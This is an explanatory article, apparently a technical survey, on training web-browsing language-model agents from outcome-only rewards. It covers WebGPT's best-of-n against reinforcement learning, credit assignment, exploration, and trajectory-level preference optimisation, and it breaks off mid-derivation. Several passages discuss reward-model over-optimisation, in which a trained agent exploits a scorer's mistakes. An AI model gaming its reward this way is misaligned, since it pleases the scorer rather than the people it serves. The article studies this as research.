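# Training web-browsing language models from outcome-only feedback: trajectory preferences and learned exploration

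## What is outcome-only training of a browsing agent?

A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser. It receives a task in ordinary language, issues commands such as search, click and scroll, and reads the resulting pages until it submits an answer or finishes what it was asked to do on a website. In outcome-only training, the agent receives one score for the whole attempt rather than scores for individual searches and clicks. The score depends on how the attempt ended, such as whether the answer was right or whether the agent bought the correct item.

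Outcome-only training is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Checking the final result is easier than grading forty clicks, which takes someone who knows which clicks were good. Tasks also usually have more than one good route, which is partly why *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checked results instead of comparing an agent's clicks with a reference list.

One example task is "When was the last time I bought shampoo". Suppose the agent starts on a shop's home page, logged in as the customer. It opens the account page, then the list of past orders, then the newest order, which doesn't include shampoo. It goes back and opens the next order, which doesn't include any either. It goes back again, turns to the second page of the list, opens an order from March that includes shampoo, and answers with the date. This takes nine actions, including the answer.

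### The loop and its record

At every step the agent receives an observation and outputs an action. The observation is the current page as raw HTML, a screenshot, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact outline of the page's text, links and buttons. The set of possible actions can be small. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues) gave OpenAI's early browsing model ten commands, including searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, going back, and quoting a passage to use later as a reference. At evaluation, the model could take at most 100 actions per question. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that works from screenshots and has 13 tools, including dragging the mouse and switching tabs. Its loop ends when the agent calls a "done" tool with its final answer, when it runs out of steps, or when the browser fails.

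The full record of one attempt (the task, every action, every page seen, the final answer) is a trajectory. The model, seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, is the policy. Write $u$ for the task together with the starting page, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$, $o_t$ for the page that comes back, and $h_t$ for everything that has happened before step $t$. The probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces a trajectory $\tau$ of $n$ actions is then

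$$p_\theta(\tau \mid u) \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\;\times\;\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The product on the left covers the agent's choices. The product on the right covers the web's responses, such as how likely a page is to appear after a given click. Training can change only the agent's choices, since adjusting $\theta$ doesn't affect what the shop's server sends back. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) therefore write the probability of a trajectory as the product of action probabilities alone. Because the model would otherwise also learn to write order pages, they mask the page text during training so that only the agent's own words count toward the loss.

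These products shrink quickly as the number of actions grows. If the policy gives each of the nine actions in the shampoo attempt a probability of 0.9, it chooses that exact sequence about 39% of the time.

### Why the agent has to look

A browsing agent cannot tell what an order contains until it opens the order. Because information is hidden in this way, most work in the field describes browsing as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the true state changes as the agent acts and the agent observes only part of it. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) includes the page's full underlying structure, the session and the state of the site in that hidden state. In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) give the example of a restaurant booking, where the agent cannot know which tables are free before it tries to reserve one. In *Meta-RL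 Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, as a fully observable contrast, since the whole board is in view from the start and the difficulty lies in planning.

Agents also lose access to pages they have already seen, because web pages are long and a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. WebGPT started each step with a fresh context, so it remembered only what was in the written summary of the session. Putta and colleagues keep the agent's past actions and the current page but drop earlier pages, because one page's code can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Yang and colleagues keep the agent's past reasoning and short messages about what each action did, and found that adding only the latest screenshot was enough for the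 agent to perform well. The $h_t$ in the formula is therefore an idealisation. By the time the agent opens the March order, it may have lost the text of the newest order, and would then know that order contained no shampoo only if it had written this down.

### Learning from examples, scores and comparisons

Most browsing agents start with imitation. People, or a stronger model, carry out tasks in the browser, and supervised training raises the probability of each action they took, given what was on the screen at the time. WebGPT's developers collected around 6,000 such demonstrations, without which the model could not have produced commands in a valid format. Song and colleagues stress that imitation is limited because the agent never explores for itself. If every demonstrator happened to find the shampoo in the newest order, the agent has no example of what to do when it is not there.

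In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts, so no demonstrator has to know the best route. The agent tries a task, a scoring procedure returns a reward $R(\tau)$, and the training algorithm makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable.

An agent trained hard on any score tends to drift, sometimes towards behaviour that pleases the scorer and nobody else. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, a fixed earlier model that is often the product of imitation. The training objective becomes

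$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. The KL divergence measures how differently the two policies distribute probability over actions, and is zero when they are identical. $\beta$ controls the penalty for this difference. A large $\beta$ keeps the agent close to its initial behavior, including its mistakes, while a small one lets it change more, with more risk of going wrong.

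Training can also use comparisons. A preference pair contains two answers, or two whole attempts, for the same task, with the better one labelled. The label can come from people or from scores. Song and colleagues, for example, pair an expert's trajectory with the agent's own and prefer the one with the higher reward, discarding the pair if the rewards are equal. A developer can fit a reward model to such pairs and run reinforcement learning against it, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model.

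### Where the score comes from

For open-ended questions, the score may be based on human preferences. One of WebGPT's questions, for example, was how to train the neighbourhood crows to bring gifts, which has no answer key. Nakano and colleagues showed people two answers to the same question, each with its quoted references, and asked which was better. They used these comparisons to train a reward model in which the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely people are to prefer one over the other. During reinforcement learning, the agent received this score at the end of each episode. The reward model took only the question, answer and references as input, so a wasteful search earned the same score as an efficient one if both led to the same answer and references.

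The shampoo question does have an answer key, so an exact check is enough. WebArena has 812 tasks on working, self-hosted websites, including a shop, a forum and a code repository, and scores each task by whether the agent achieved the goal. For questions, the scorer may require an answer identical to the annotated one, or accept any answer that contains it. For tasks that change something, such as posting a message, a program inspects the website's database or pages. These checks can still be wrong. *WebArena Verified*, a later audit of all 812 tasks, reports repairing misaligned evaluations and replacing substring matching with stricter comparisons. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on 789 tasks from the repaired version.

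An exact check can also give partial credit. In *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which is built from 1.18 million real product listings, the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request, and its reward is the share of the requirements the item meets. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. This sets four requirements: two attributes, one colour option and a price limit. A waterproof black-and-blue shoe at 80 dollars with hard soles meets three of them and earns 0.75. A further factor lowers the reward if the product is the wrong type. Published results give either the task score, which is the average reward times 100, or the success rate, which counts only perfect purchases. The two can differ widely, so it matters which one a paper reports.

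On the live web, there is often no answer key or database that the trainer can check, so developers use a judge model, a language model that scores attempts in place of a human or a rule. Yang and colleagues give their judge the task, the final response, recent screenshots and the history of actions. The agent earns a positive reward if the judge accepts the attempt and the output follows the required format, a negative reward if repeated format errors end the attempt, and zero otherwise. A typical training run took 43,200 calls to GPT-4.1 and cost about $545, which is why they also trained a small judge of their own. The judge's input covers more than the ending, but the agent still receives one score for the whole trajectory.

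Some language-model judges only compare the agent's final answer with a reference answer. BrowseComp uses such a judge for its 1,266 questions, which ask for facts that are hard to find but have short, verifiable answers. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure. The best systems now answer most BrowseComp questions correctly. OpenAI's launch post for *GPT-6 Astra*, its newest model in September 2026, lists 91.5% for that model and between 87% and 91% for three others.

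### Credit assignment and exploration

Suppose the agent does everything right for eight steps, finds the March order, and then copies the delivery date instead of the purchase date. It scores zero, and that score does not distinguish the eight good actions from the bad one. Working out which steps caused the result is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as trajectories get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment, reports that typical agent trajectories run from 10 to more than 100 turns. It notes that under the simplest methods, a single wrong tool call at turn three receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Unhelpful steps are also rewarded when the agent succeeds, such as wandering through the returns policy before finding the right order.

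The other difficulty is exploration, and the word covers two things that are easy to confuse.

Training exploration means varying the agent's behaviour during data collection so that some good trajectories appear. Suppose the current policy usually stops after the first page of orders and opens the second only 2% of the time. If a task needs the second page, there is an 85% chance that none of eight attempts will reach it. All eight then fail, and comparing them teaches the agent nothing about turning the page.

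In-task exploration means gathering information within one attempt. The agent that opens an order, finds no shampoo and turns to the second page is exploring in this sense, even if it behaves the same way every time it meets the task. An agent can also vary its behavior across attempts while doing little in-task exploration, for example by trying a hundred different search phrases over a hundred attempts but always answering from the first result.

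There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a reward for the final answer encourages an agent to explore. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, points out that conventional reinforcement learning confines exploration to training. If the current state already holds everything relevant, gathering information has no value, and the best policy is a fixed one that can simply reproduce answers memorised in training. The paper contrasts this with a setting where the agent is uncertain which problem it faces. With four equally likely answers, a policy that cannot adapt is right a quarter of the time, while one that rules out candidates as it goes can always find the right answer eventually.

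Browsing resembles the uncertain setting because order histories differ between customers, so memorised dates don't help with a new customer. If 60% of customers have their latest shampoo order on the first page, an agent can score above 60% only by turning the page when necessary, barring lucky guesses. Rewarding the final score can therefore teach an agent to look further, provided that exploration during training produces some attempts that do. In practice, this often fails to happen. Jiang and colleagues observe that agents trained with reinforcement learning often settle into a fixed policy and struggle to explore when they face a new task.

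An agent can also explore too much. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes the aim as gathering the information that the task requires and no more. A plain right-or-wrong reward doesn't penalize extra searching. Unless the developer adds a penalty per step or discounts later rewards, an agent that finds the shampoo in nine actions gets the same score of one as an agent that opens every order since the account began, as long as the second agent finishes within its step limit.

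## How was WebGPT trained, and why did best-of-n beat reinforcement learning?

OpenAI built WebGPT in 2021 by fine-tuning the language model GPT-3. The developers first trained the agent to imitate people, then tried two ways to improve its answers. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, needed no further training of the agent, which attempted each question up to 64 times before a reward model picked the best answer. Best-of-n gave clearly better answers, although both methods optimized for the same reward model's score.

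### The text browser

At each step, the model received a block of plain text in place of a screen and replied with one command. In the crow example from Nakano and colleagues, the text contains the question, one passage the model has already quoted, its four past actions (a search, a click, a quote and a step back), part of the search results, and the number of actions left (96). Because every step began with a fresh context, if the model read a page without quoting it, later steps showed only the click that had opened it.

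A command in the wrong format had no effect but still used up an action. Browsing ended when the model chose to stop, ran out of actions, or reached the limit on the total length of its quotes. The model then wrote its answer using only the question and its quotes.

Most of the questions came from ELI5, a dataset drawn from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". To keep the model from finding and copying existing replies, the developers removed search results from Reddit and Quora and blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question.

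### What people were asked to judge

Fifty-six contractors spent roughly 1,550 hours on 6,209 browsing demonstrations (about 15 minutes each) and roughly 3,600 hours on 21,548 answer comparisons (about 10 minutes each). Two contractors comparing the same answers agreed 73% of the time.

In the full comparison procedure, a contractor read both answers, rated how trustworthy their sources were, marked how well the references supported each claim, scored several aspects separately, and then gave an overall verdict. Nakano and colleagues trained on only the overall verdict, and merged "better" with "much better". They tried having the reward model predict some of the other ratings too, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. John Schulman, one of the project's leaders, said on the podcast TalkRL in 2022 that this was frustrating because a process that might take half an hour yielded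 "one bit of information".

About 16,000 of the comparisons went into training the reward model, and the rest served for evaluation. Write $q$ for the question, $A$ and $B$ for two answers with their references, and $r$ for the reward model's score. Training fits the scores so that

$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(q,A)-r(q,B))}}.$$

A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of being preferred.

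WebGPT's contractors compared answers, not the searches that led to them, so WebGPT did not use preference optimisation over trajectories. Their preferences could affect how the agent browsed only through the score of its final answer.

### Reinforcement learning on whole episodes

Each training episode covered a complete attempt, from the first search to the written answer. The developers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO also trains a second network to predict how a partly finished episode will turn out. It makes actions more likely when the episode goes better than predicted and less likely when it goes worse.

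The agent received the reward model's score at the end, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the imitation model. The penalty applied to every token that the agent wrote, whether in a search query or in the answer:

$$R(\tau) \;=\; r(q,A)\;-\;\beta\sum_{k}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(w_k\mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_k\mid \cdot)}, \qquad \beta = 0.02.$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th token and the dot stands for everything in the agent's context at that point. The sum's expected value is the KL divergence for the episode, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The largest model stopped training at about 12 nats, where the penalty was only 0.24 points.

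Nakano and colleagues randomly set the maximum number of browsing actions between 20 and 100 for each episode. After each browsing episode, they added 15 more in which the agent answered the question again from the same quotes without browsing. They tried this because they had noticed that answering explained slightly more of the variation in the score than browsing did, despite taking far fewer steps. The extra episodes roughly doubled sample efficiency.

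Reusing a browsing session for several answers saved effort. If a session takes 50 actions and an answer takes one, sixteen scored answers require 816 steps when each has its own session, but 66 when they share one. Scores from a shared session are also easier to learn from, because the quotes are identical and any difference between the scores must come from the writing.

The extra episodes contained no clicks, so they gave the agent no more practice at searching. It still had to learn where to look from one noisy score per session, spread over dozens of actions. Better predictions from PPO's second network might have helped browsing a little, but the doubling could also have come entirely from faster learning of how to write, which was already the easier part of the task to learn.

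Even with this shortcut, training was slow. Each PPO iteration collected 65,536 steps from 256 browsers running in parallel and took several hours. Training of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, stopped after 18 iterations, or around 1.2 million steps.

### Best-of-n and its price

In best-of-n, the agent makes $n$ complete attempts at the same question, each with its own searches, and the user receives the answer the reward model ranks highest. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 attempts. With the largest model, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation agent to a single answer from it 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning agent's answers to the imitation agent's 58% of the time.

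On the reward model's scale, these figures correspond to leads of 0.75 and 0.32 points, so best-of-64 improved answers more than twice as much as reinforcement learning did. If the scale is accurate, people comparing the two methods directly would choose best-of-64 about 61% of the time. Even sampling only four answers gave a significant boost, according to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*.

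Reinforcement learning had looked better earlier in the project, but much of its advantage over the imitation agent disappeared once the developers properly tuned how many passes the imitation agent made over the demonstrations and how randomly it sampled its words. They could easily have reached a different conclusion if they had left this baseline badly tuned.

Best-of-n worked little better with the reinforcement learning agent than with the imitation agent, so the final WebGPT system did not use reinforcement learning. People preferred the system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

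Best-of-n has to be paid for again with every question. Sixty-four attempts of up to 100 actions each can mean 6,400 browsing actions, against at most 100 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning. To work out how many attempts were worthwhile, the developers needed to predict the quality of best-of-n for many values of $n$ without hiring people to judge each one. They sampled $N$ answers to a question, sorted them from worst to best by the original reward model, and calculated

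$$\hat R_n \;=\; \sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\;R^{\mathrm{val}}(S_i).$$

The fraction is the chance that answer $S_i$ scores highest in a random group of $n$ answers. With four answers and groups of two, the chances for the second-worst, second-best and best answers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. $R^{\mathrm{val}}$ is the score from a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons. The highest-scoring of 64 answers wins partly because the first model overrates it, which is why the second model needs separate data.

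In WebGPT's experiments, making several attempts at each question was usually a good use of computing power, but only up to a point. The most efficient number of attempts was 4 for the smallest model, with 760 million parameters, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and 64 for the largest. A developer with little computing power is therefore better off using a larger model than running a small one dozens of times. Reinforcement learning was still useful when there was only enough computing power for one attempt.

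Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* that best-of-n over independent agents saturates quickly. With a budget of 100 agents, they got better results than independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks by splitting the agents into collaborating teams of ten and keeping the best team's result. The tasks were in areas such as formal proofs and GPU code, where a verifier could score every attempt.

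Browsing agents often lack such a verifier. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) finds that agents keep getting more likely to succeed at least once as they make more attempts, but their ability to identify the successful attempt lags behind. The paper also tests GPT-5 as an outside judge and concludes that unreliable selection limits the practical value of parallel attempts.

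### Four explanations for the gap

Nakano and colleagues offered four possible reasons why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning, but ran no experiment that isolates any of them. Unlike the preference percentages, which were measured, these reasons are conjectures, some better supported than others.

The simplest explanation for why best-of-n beat reinforcement learning is that 64 attempts use more computing power than one, so the main comparison did not give the two methods equal resources. A fairer test would have let the reinforcement learning agent use the same 6,400 actions on a question, in one long session or several.

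Best-of-n also benefits from hindsight. The agent has to choose pages before reading them, but the reward model scores the answer afterwards. Suppose that ten search results look equally promising, only one has a really good explanation, and the agent opens two of them per attempt. Each attempt has a 20% chance of finding the good page, but the chance that at least one of 16 independent attempts finds it is 97%. The reward model then has a good chance of picking a successful one. Reinforcement learning can't teach the agent which of ten identical-looking links to click. In the earlier formula for a trajectory's probability, training changes only the agent's choices, while best-of-n also selects for favourable responses from the web.

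An agent could also find the page by opening all ten results in one attempt. That would fit comfortably within 100 actions, and it is the kind of in-task exploration one would hope an agent could learn. So if hindsight is the right explanation, it suggests that this training run hadn't taught the agent to search well enough for one attempt to match 64. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't teach good searching. OpenAI wrote that best-of-64 won "perhaps in part" because it got to browse many more websites.

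WebGPT's reward model scored each answer separately. In *TRACE* (2026), a later method for choosing among completed search trajectories, the score of one attempt can depend on evidence found in the others.

The third explanation is that reinforcement learning may have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as over-optimisation. The reward model's training data came mostly from imitation agents and best-of-n, so it may have been less reliable on the kinds of answers that reinforcement learning produced. The WebGPT experiments provide some indirect evidence for this. The second reward model predicted human preferences well for best-of-n, but the developers vouched for it only where reinforcement learning was not involved.

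The two methods also moved the agent by very different amounts. A standard formula puts the KL divergence of best-of-n at $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 3.2 nats for 64 attempts. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that this formula, which many papers had assumed was exact, gives an upper bound. Reinforcement learning moved the agent about 12 nats and gained less. However, this distance is a poor measure of how strongly each method optimized the score, because much of the change in a policy may have nothing to do with the reward.

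In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested over-optimisation more directly, in a setting without browsing. One large reward model stood in for the human judges, and smaller reward models learned to imitate it. The researchers then optimised against a small model and measured the "true" score, which came from the large one. At first, reinforcement learning had to raise the small model's score further than best-of-n did to achieve the same true improvement, but its true score later reached a higher peak. Over-optimisation could therefore explain WebGPT's result if reinforcement learning there stopped short of its peak, but these experiments give no reason to expect best-of-n to win in general. They also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, so the penalty in WebGPT may not have offered much protection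 beyond what stopping earlier would have given.

The last explanation is that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning and best-of-n does not. The developers could try only a few settings because each iteration took hours and human evaluations were noisy and expensive. More tuning might have raised the result above 58%.

### Why combining the methods added so little

Nakano and colleagues suggested two reasons why reinforcement learning improved the agent's average answers without also improving its best ones. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n optimise the same reward model, so reinforcement learning may already have achieved much of the possible gain in reward, including gains that come from the reward model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning also reduces the entropy of the policy, "which hurts exploration".

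Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over possible actions. An agent that chooses equally among four links has an entropy of 1.39 nats, compared with 0.17 nats for one that picks one link 97% of the time and each of the others 1%. Exploration here means variety between attempts, which is closer to training exploration than to in-task exploration.

Reinforcement learning could improve a single attempt without improving the best of 64 if it also made the agent's answers less varied. If the scores of an agent's answers to one question follow a bell curve, the best of 64 will on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose an imitation agent's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and training raises the mean by 0.32 but narrows the standard deviation to 0.36. The best of 64 is then no better than before. These spreads are invented for illustration.

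It is unknown whether this happened in WebGPT. The developers monitored entropy during training, but they did not vary it to measure its effect on best-of-n. They had also decided against an entropy bonus, the usual reward for staying varied, because they considered the KL penalty a more principled way to prevent entropy collapse. They may have observed the loss of entropy, but they only conjectured that it did harm.

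DeepMind ran a similar comparison a few months later. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a quotation as evidence. The system sent the user's question to Google unchanged and gave the model text from the results, so the model did not learn to browse. Human raters judged whether each answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation.

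| Share of good answers | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, one attempt | 50.4% | 60.9% |
| Factual questions, best of 64 | 80.0% | 74.8% |
| ELI5 questions, one attempt | 36.4% | 46.3% |
| ELI5 questions, best of many | 57.9% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

Reinforcement learning improved single attempts on both sets of questions. With best-of-n selection, it fell behind on factual questions but stayed ahead on ELI5, the source of most of WebGPT's questions, at every number of attempts tested. Menick and colleagues likewise proposed that the poor result on factual questions came from lost diversity, and also from using a larger share of ELI5 questions in reinforcement learning. The evidence is thin either way, since there were only 115 factual questions and the gap of about five points is within the margin of error. Still, the improvement on ELI5 makes it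 hard to argue that reinforcement learning generally hurts best-of-n results.

GopherCite also doesn't settle whether best-of-n won because it could visit more websites and judge them in hindsight. Selection beat reinforcement learning there without any learned browsing, but the system showed different search results to different attempts, so the reward model was still choosing among answers based on different pages.

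More recent agents benefit from repeated attempts even after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues found that their small web agent solved over 90% of tasks on three live-web benchmarks when a task counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. That measure assumes a perfect scorer, so it shows that the attempts still varied usefully, but not that a real scorer could pick out the successful ones. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) added verifier-guided computation to an agent already trained with reinforcement learning and gained 12.1 points on average. This is closer to the combination of reinforcement learning and best-of-n that disappointed in WebGPT. The verifier may matter here, since WebGPT used one reward model both for training and for choosing answers.

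The worry about entropy has held up better as a description of what can go wrong during training. In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring. This happens in a loop, where training makes successful actions more probable, so the agent tries fewer alternatives and has fewer chances to discover anything better. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how common training objectives produce this decline, and reports better results from methods that counteract it, in mathematics and on AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate simulated apps.

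As one remedy, WebGPT's developers suggested training the agent for the quality of its best attempt instead of its average one. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) develops such an objective.

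## How does preference optimisation extend from one answer to a whole trajectory?

WebGPT's contractors compared finished answers, and their judgements affected its browsing only through a reward model and reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without either. Its inventors derived it for a single response to a prompt, and other researchers later replaced the response with a whole attempt at a task. The formula hardly changes, but the argument behind it holds only if the agent's history and action determine the next page. If the next page depends on chance, training can reward lucky attempts instead of good decisions.

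### DPO for a single answer

The starting point is the usual objective with its KL penalty, applied to one question $q$ and one answer $A$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid q)}\big[r(q,A)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid q)\big).$$

This problem has a known exact solution, on which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built their method:

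$$\pi^*(A\mid q)=\frac{1}{Z(q)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid q)\,e^{r(q,A)/\beta},\qquad Z(q)=\sum_{A'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A'\mid q)\,e^{r(q,A')/\beta}.$$

Under $\pi^*$, the probability of each answer is its probability under the reference policy times a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, divided by the normaliser $Z(q)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this formula into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(q)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ for any policy $\pi$. This is largest when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are identical, so no policy does better than $\pi^*$.

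Suppose the reference policy gives a weak answer 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, and the strong answer's reward is higher by 0.3. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the strong answer over the weak one increase by a factor of $e^{3}\approx 20$, and its share rises to 69%. With $\beta=1$, the factor is only 1.35, and the share rises to 13%.

Nobody can compute $Z(q)$ in practice, because it sums over every answer the model could possibly write. DPO gets around this by solving the formula for the reward:

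$$r(q,A)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid q)}+\beta\log Z(q).$$

The other ingredient is the formula for comparisons that WebGPT's reward model used, known as the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the chance of people preferring $A$ to $B$ at $\sigma\big(r(q,A)-r(q,B)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers respond to the same question, so $\beta\log Z(q)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for a pair in which people preferred $A$:

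$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(A\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(B\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid q)}\right).$$

Each $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ term acts as an implicit reward. These rewards start at zero because the policy begins as a copy of the reference. Training then raises the implicit reward of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and pairs in which the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

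They also proved the general result behind the cancellation, which is that adding an amount to the reward changes neither the preferences nor the best policy if the amount depends only on the question. There is no such guarantee for an amount that depends on how an attempt unfolded, which is the kind browsing introduces.

### Putting a trajectory in place of the answer

For a browsing agent, the task $u$ replaces the question and the trajectory $\tau$ replaces the answer. A trajectory's probability is a product of the agent's choices and the web's responses. When DPO divides the new policy's probability by the reference policy's, the web's responses cancel:

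$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau\mid u)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau\mid u)}=\frac{\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\prod_t P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}{\prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)\,\prod_t P(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}.$$

The probability that a site returns a given page depends on the situation and the click, not on which policy clicked, so the developer doesn't need to know how the site behaves. The KL penalty simplifies in a similar way. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence between two policies' trajectories equals the expected sum of their divergences at each situation the agent reaches.

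Write $\tau^+$ for the preferred attempt, with $n^+$ actions, and $\tau^-$ for the rejected one, with $n^-$ actions. The loss for trajectory-level DPO is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{traj}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n^+}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^+\mid h_t^+)}-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{n^-}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^-\mid h_t^-)}\right).$$

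Song and colleagues trained their agents on pairs of whole attempts in this way in 2024. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) applies preferences between trajectories to programming, where an attempt whose code passes the tests is always preferred to one whose code fails. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) still derives the loss with one normaliser for the whole trajectory, but describes the supervision from that loss as coarse.

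The shampoo task illustrates this coarseness. Suppose a rejected attempt begins with the same six actions as the successful one, sees the same pages, and then guesses a date instead of turning to the second page of orders. The terms for the six shared actions cancel, so training concentrates on the actions after the attempts diverge. This is helpful, and step-level DPO creates such pairs deliberately. But if the rejected attempt opened the help page at the start, nothing cancels, and training gives every action in the successful attempt the same upward push, including the detour to an order without shampoo.

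### Keeping page text out of the loss

A language model processes a trajectory as one long text in which its own words alternate with text from pages. It assigns probabilities to both, so if a developer applies ordinary DPO to the whole text, the probabilities of the page text also enter the loss. They do not cancel, because they are the model's predictions of the page text, which change during training, while the site's real behaviour does not. The model then learns to predict pages from successful attempts better and pages from failed attempts worse, which does not make it better at choosing links.

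This is why developers mask the page text, which the agent still reads as context. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of masking on agents that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code and reading its output. They trained four models with and without the program output in the loss. The figures are average accuracies on two mathematics problem sets, GSM8K and MATH.

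| Model | Before preference training | Output included in loss | Output masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 61.8% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| CodeGemma 1.1 (7B) | 61.9% | 64.0% | 65.8% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7B) | 60.3% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 67.6% | 69.2% | 70.4% |

Masking added between 1.2 and 2.4 points. Xiong and colleagues point to cases where badly written code produced long, abnormal output, which the unmasked model then had to learn to predict. The problem could be worse in browsing, where pages are much longer than clicks. If a click takes 20 tokens and the page that follows takes 2,000, page text makes up 99% of the tokens in an unmasked loss.

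### Luck in the environment

The page probabilities cancel, but the derivation is not valid in general. When applied to trajectories, the single-answer formula multiplies each trajectory's probability by $e^{R(\tau)/\beta}$. Because a trajectory includes its pages, the formula makes both good actions and favourable pages more likely, but the agent can only make good actions more likely.

To find the best policy that an agent could actually follow, Xiong and colleagues work backwards from the end. At the last step no page is still to come, so the single-answer formula applies directly. One step earlier, each action may lead to several pages, and its value is the average of what the agent can achieve from each of them. Write $Q_t$ for the value of an action and $V_t$ for the value of a situation. Then $Q_n=R(\tau)$ at the last step, and at earlier steps

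$$Q_t(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\big[V_{t+1}(h_{t+1})\big].$$

At every step,

$$V_t(h_t)=\beta\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\,e^{Q_t(h_t,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(a\mid h_t)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h_t)\,e^{(Q_t(h_t,a)-V_t(h_t))/\beta}.$$

$V_t$ plays the part of $\beta\log Z(q)$, with a separate value for each situation. Solving the policy formula for $Q_t$ and adding up all the steps gives

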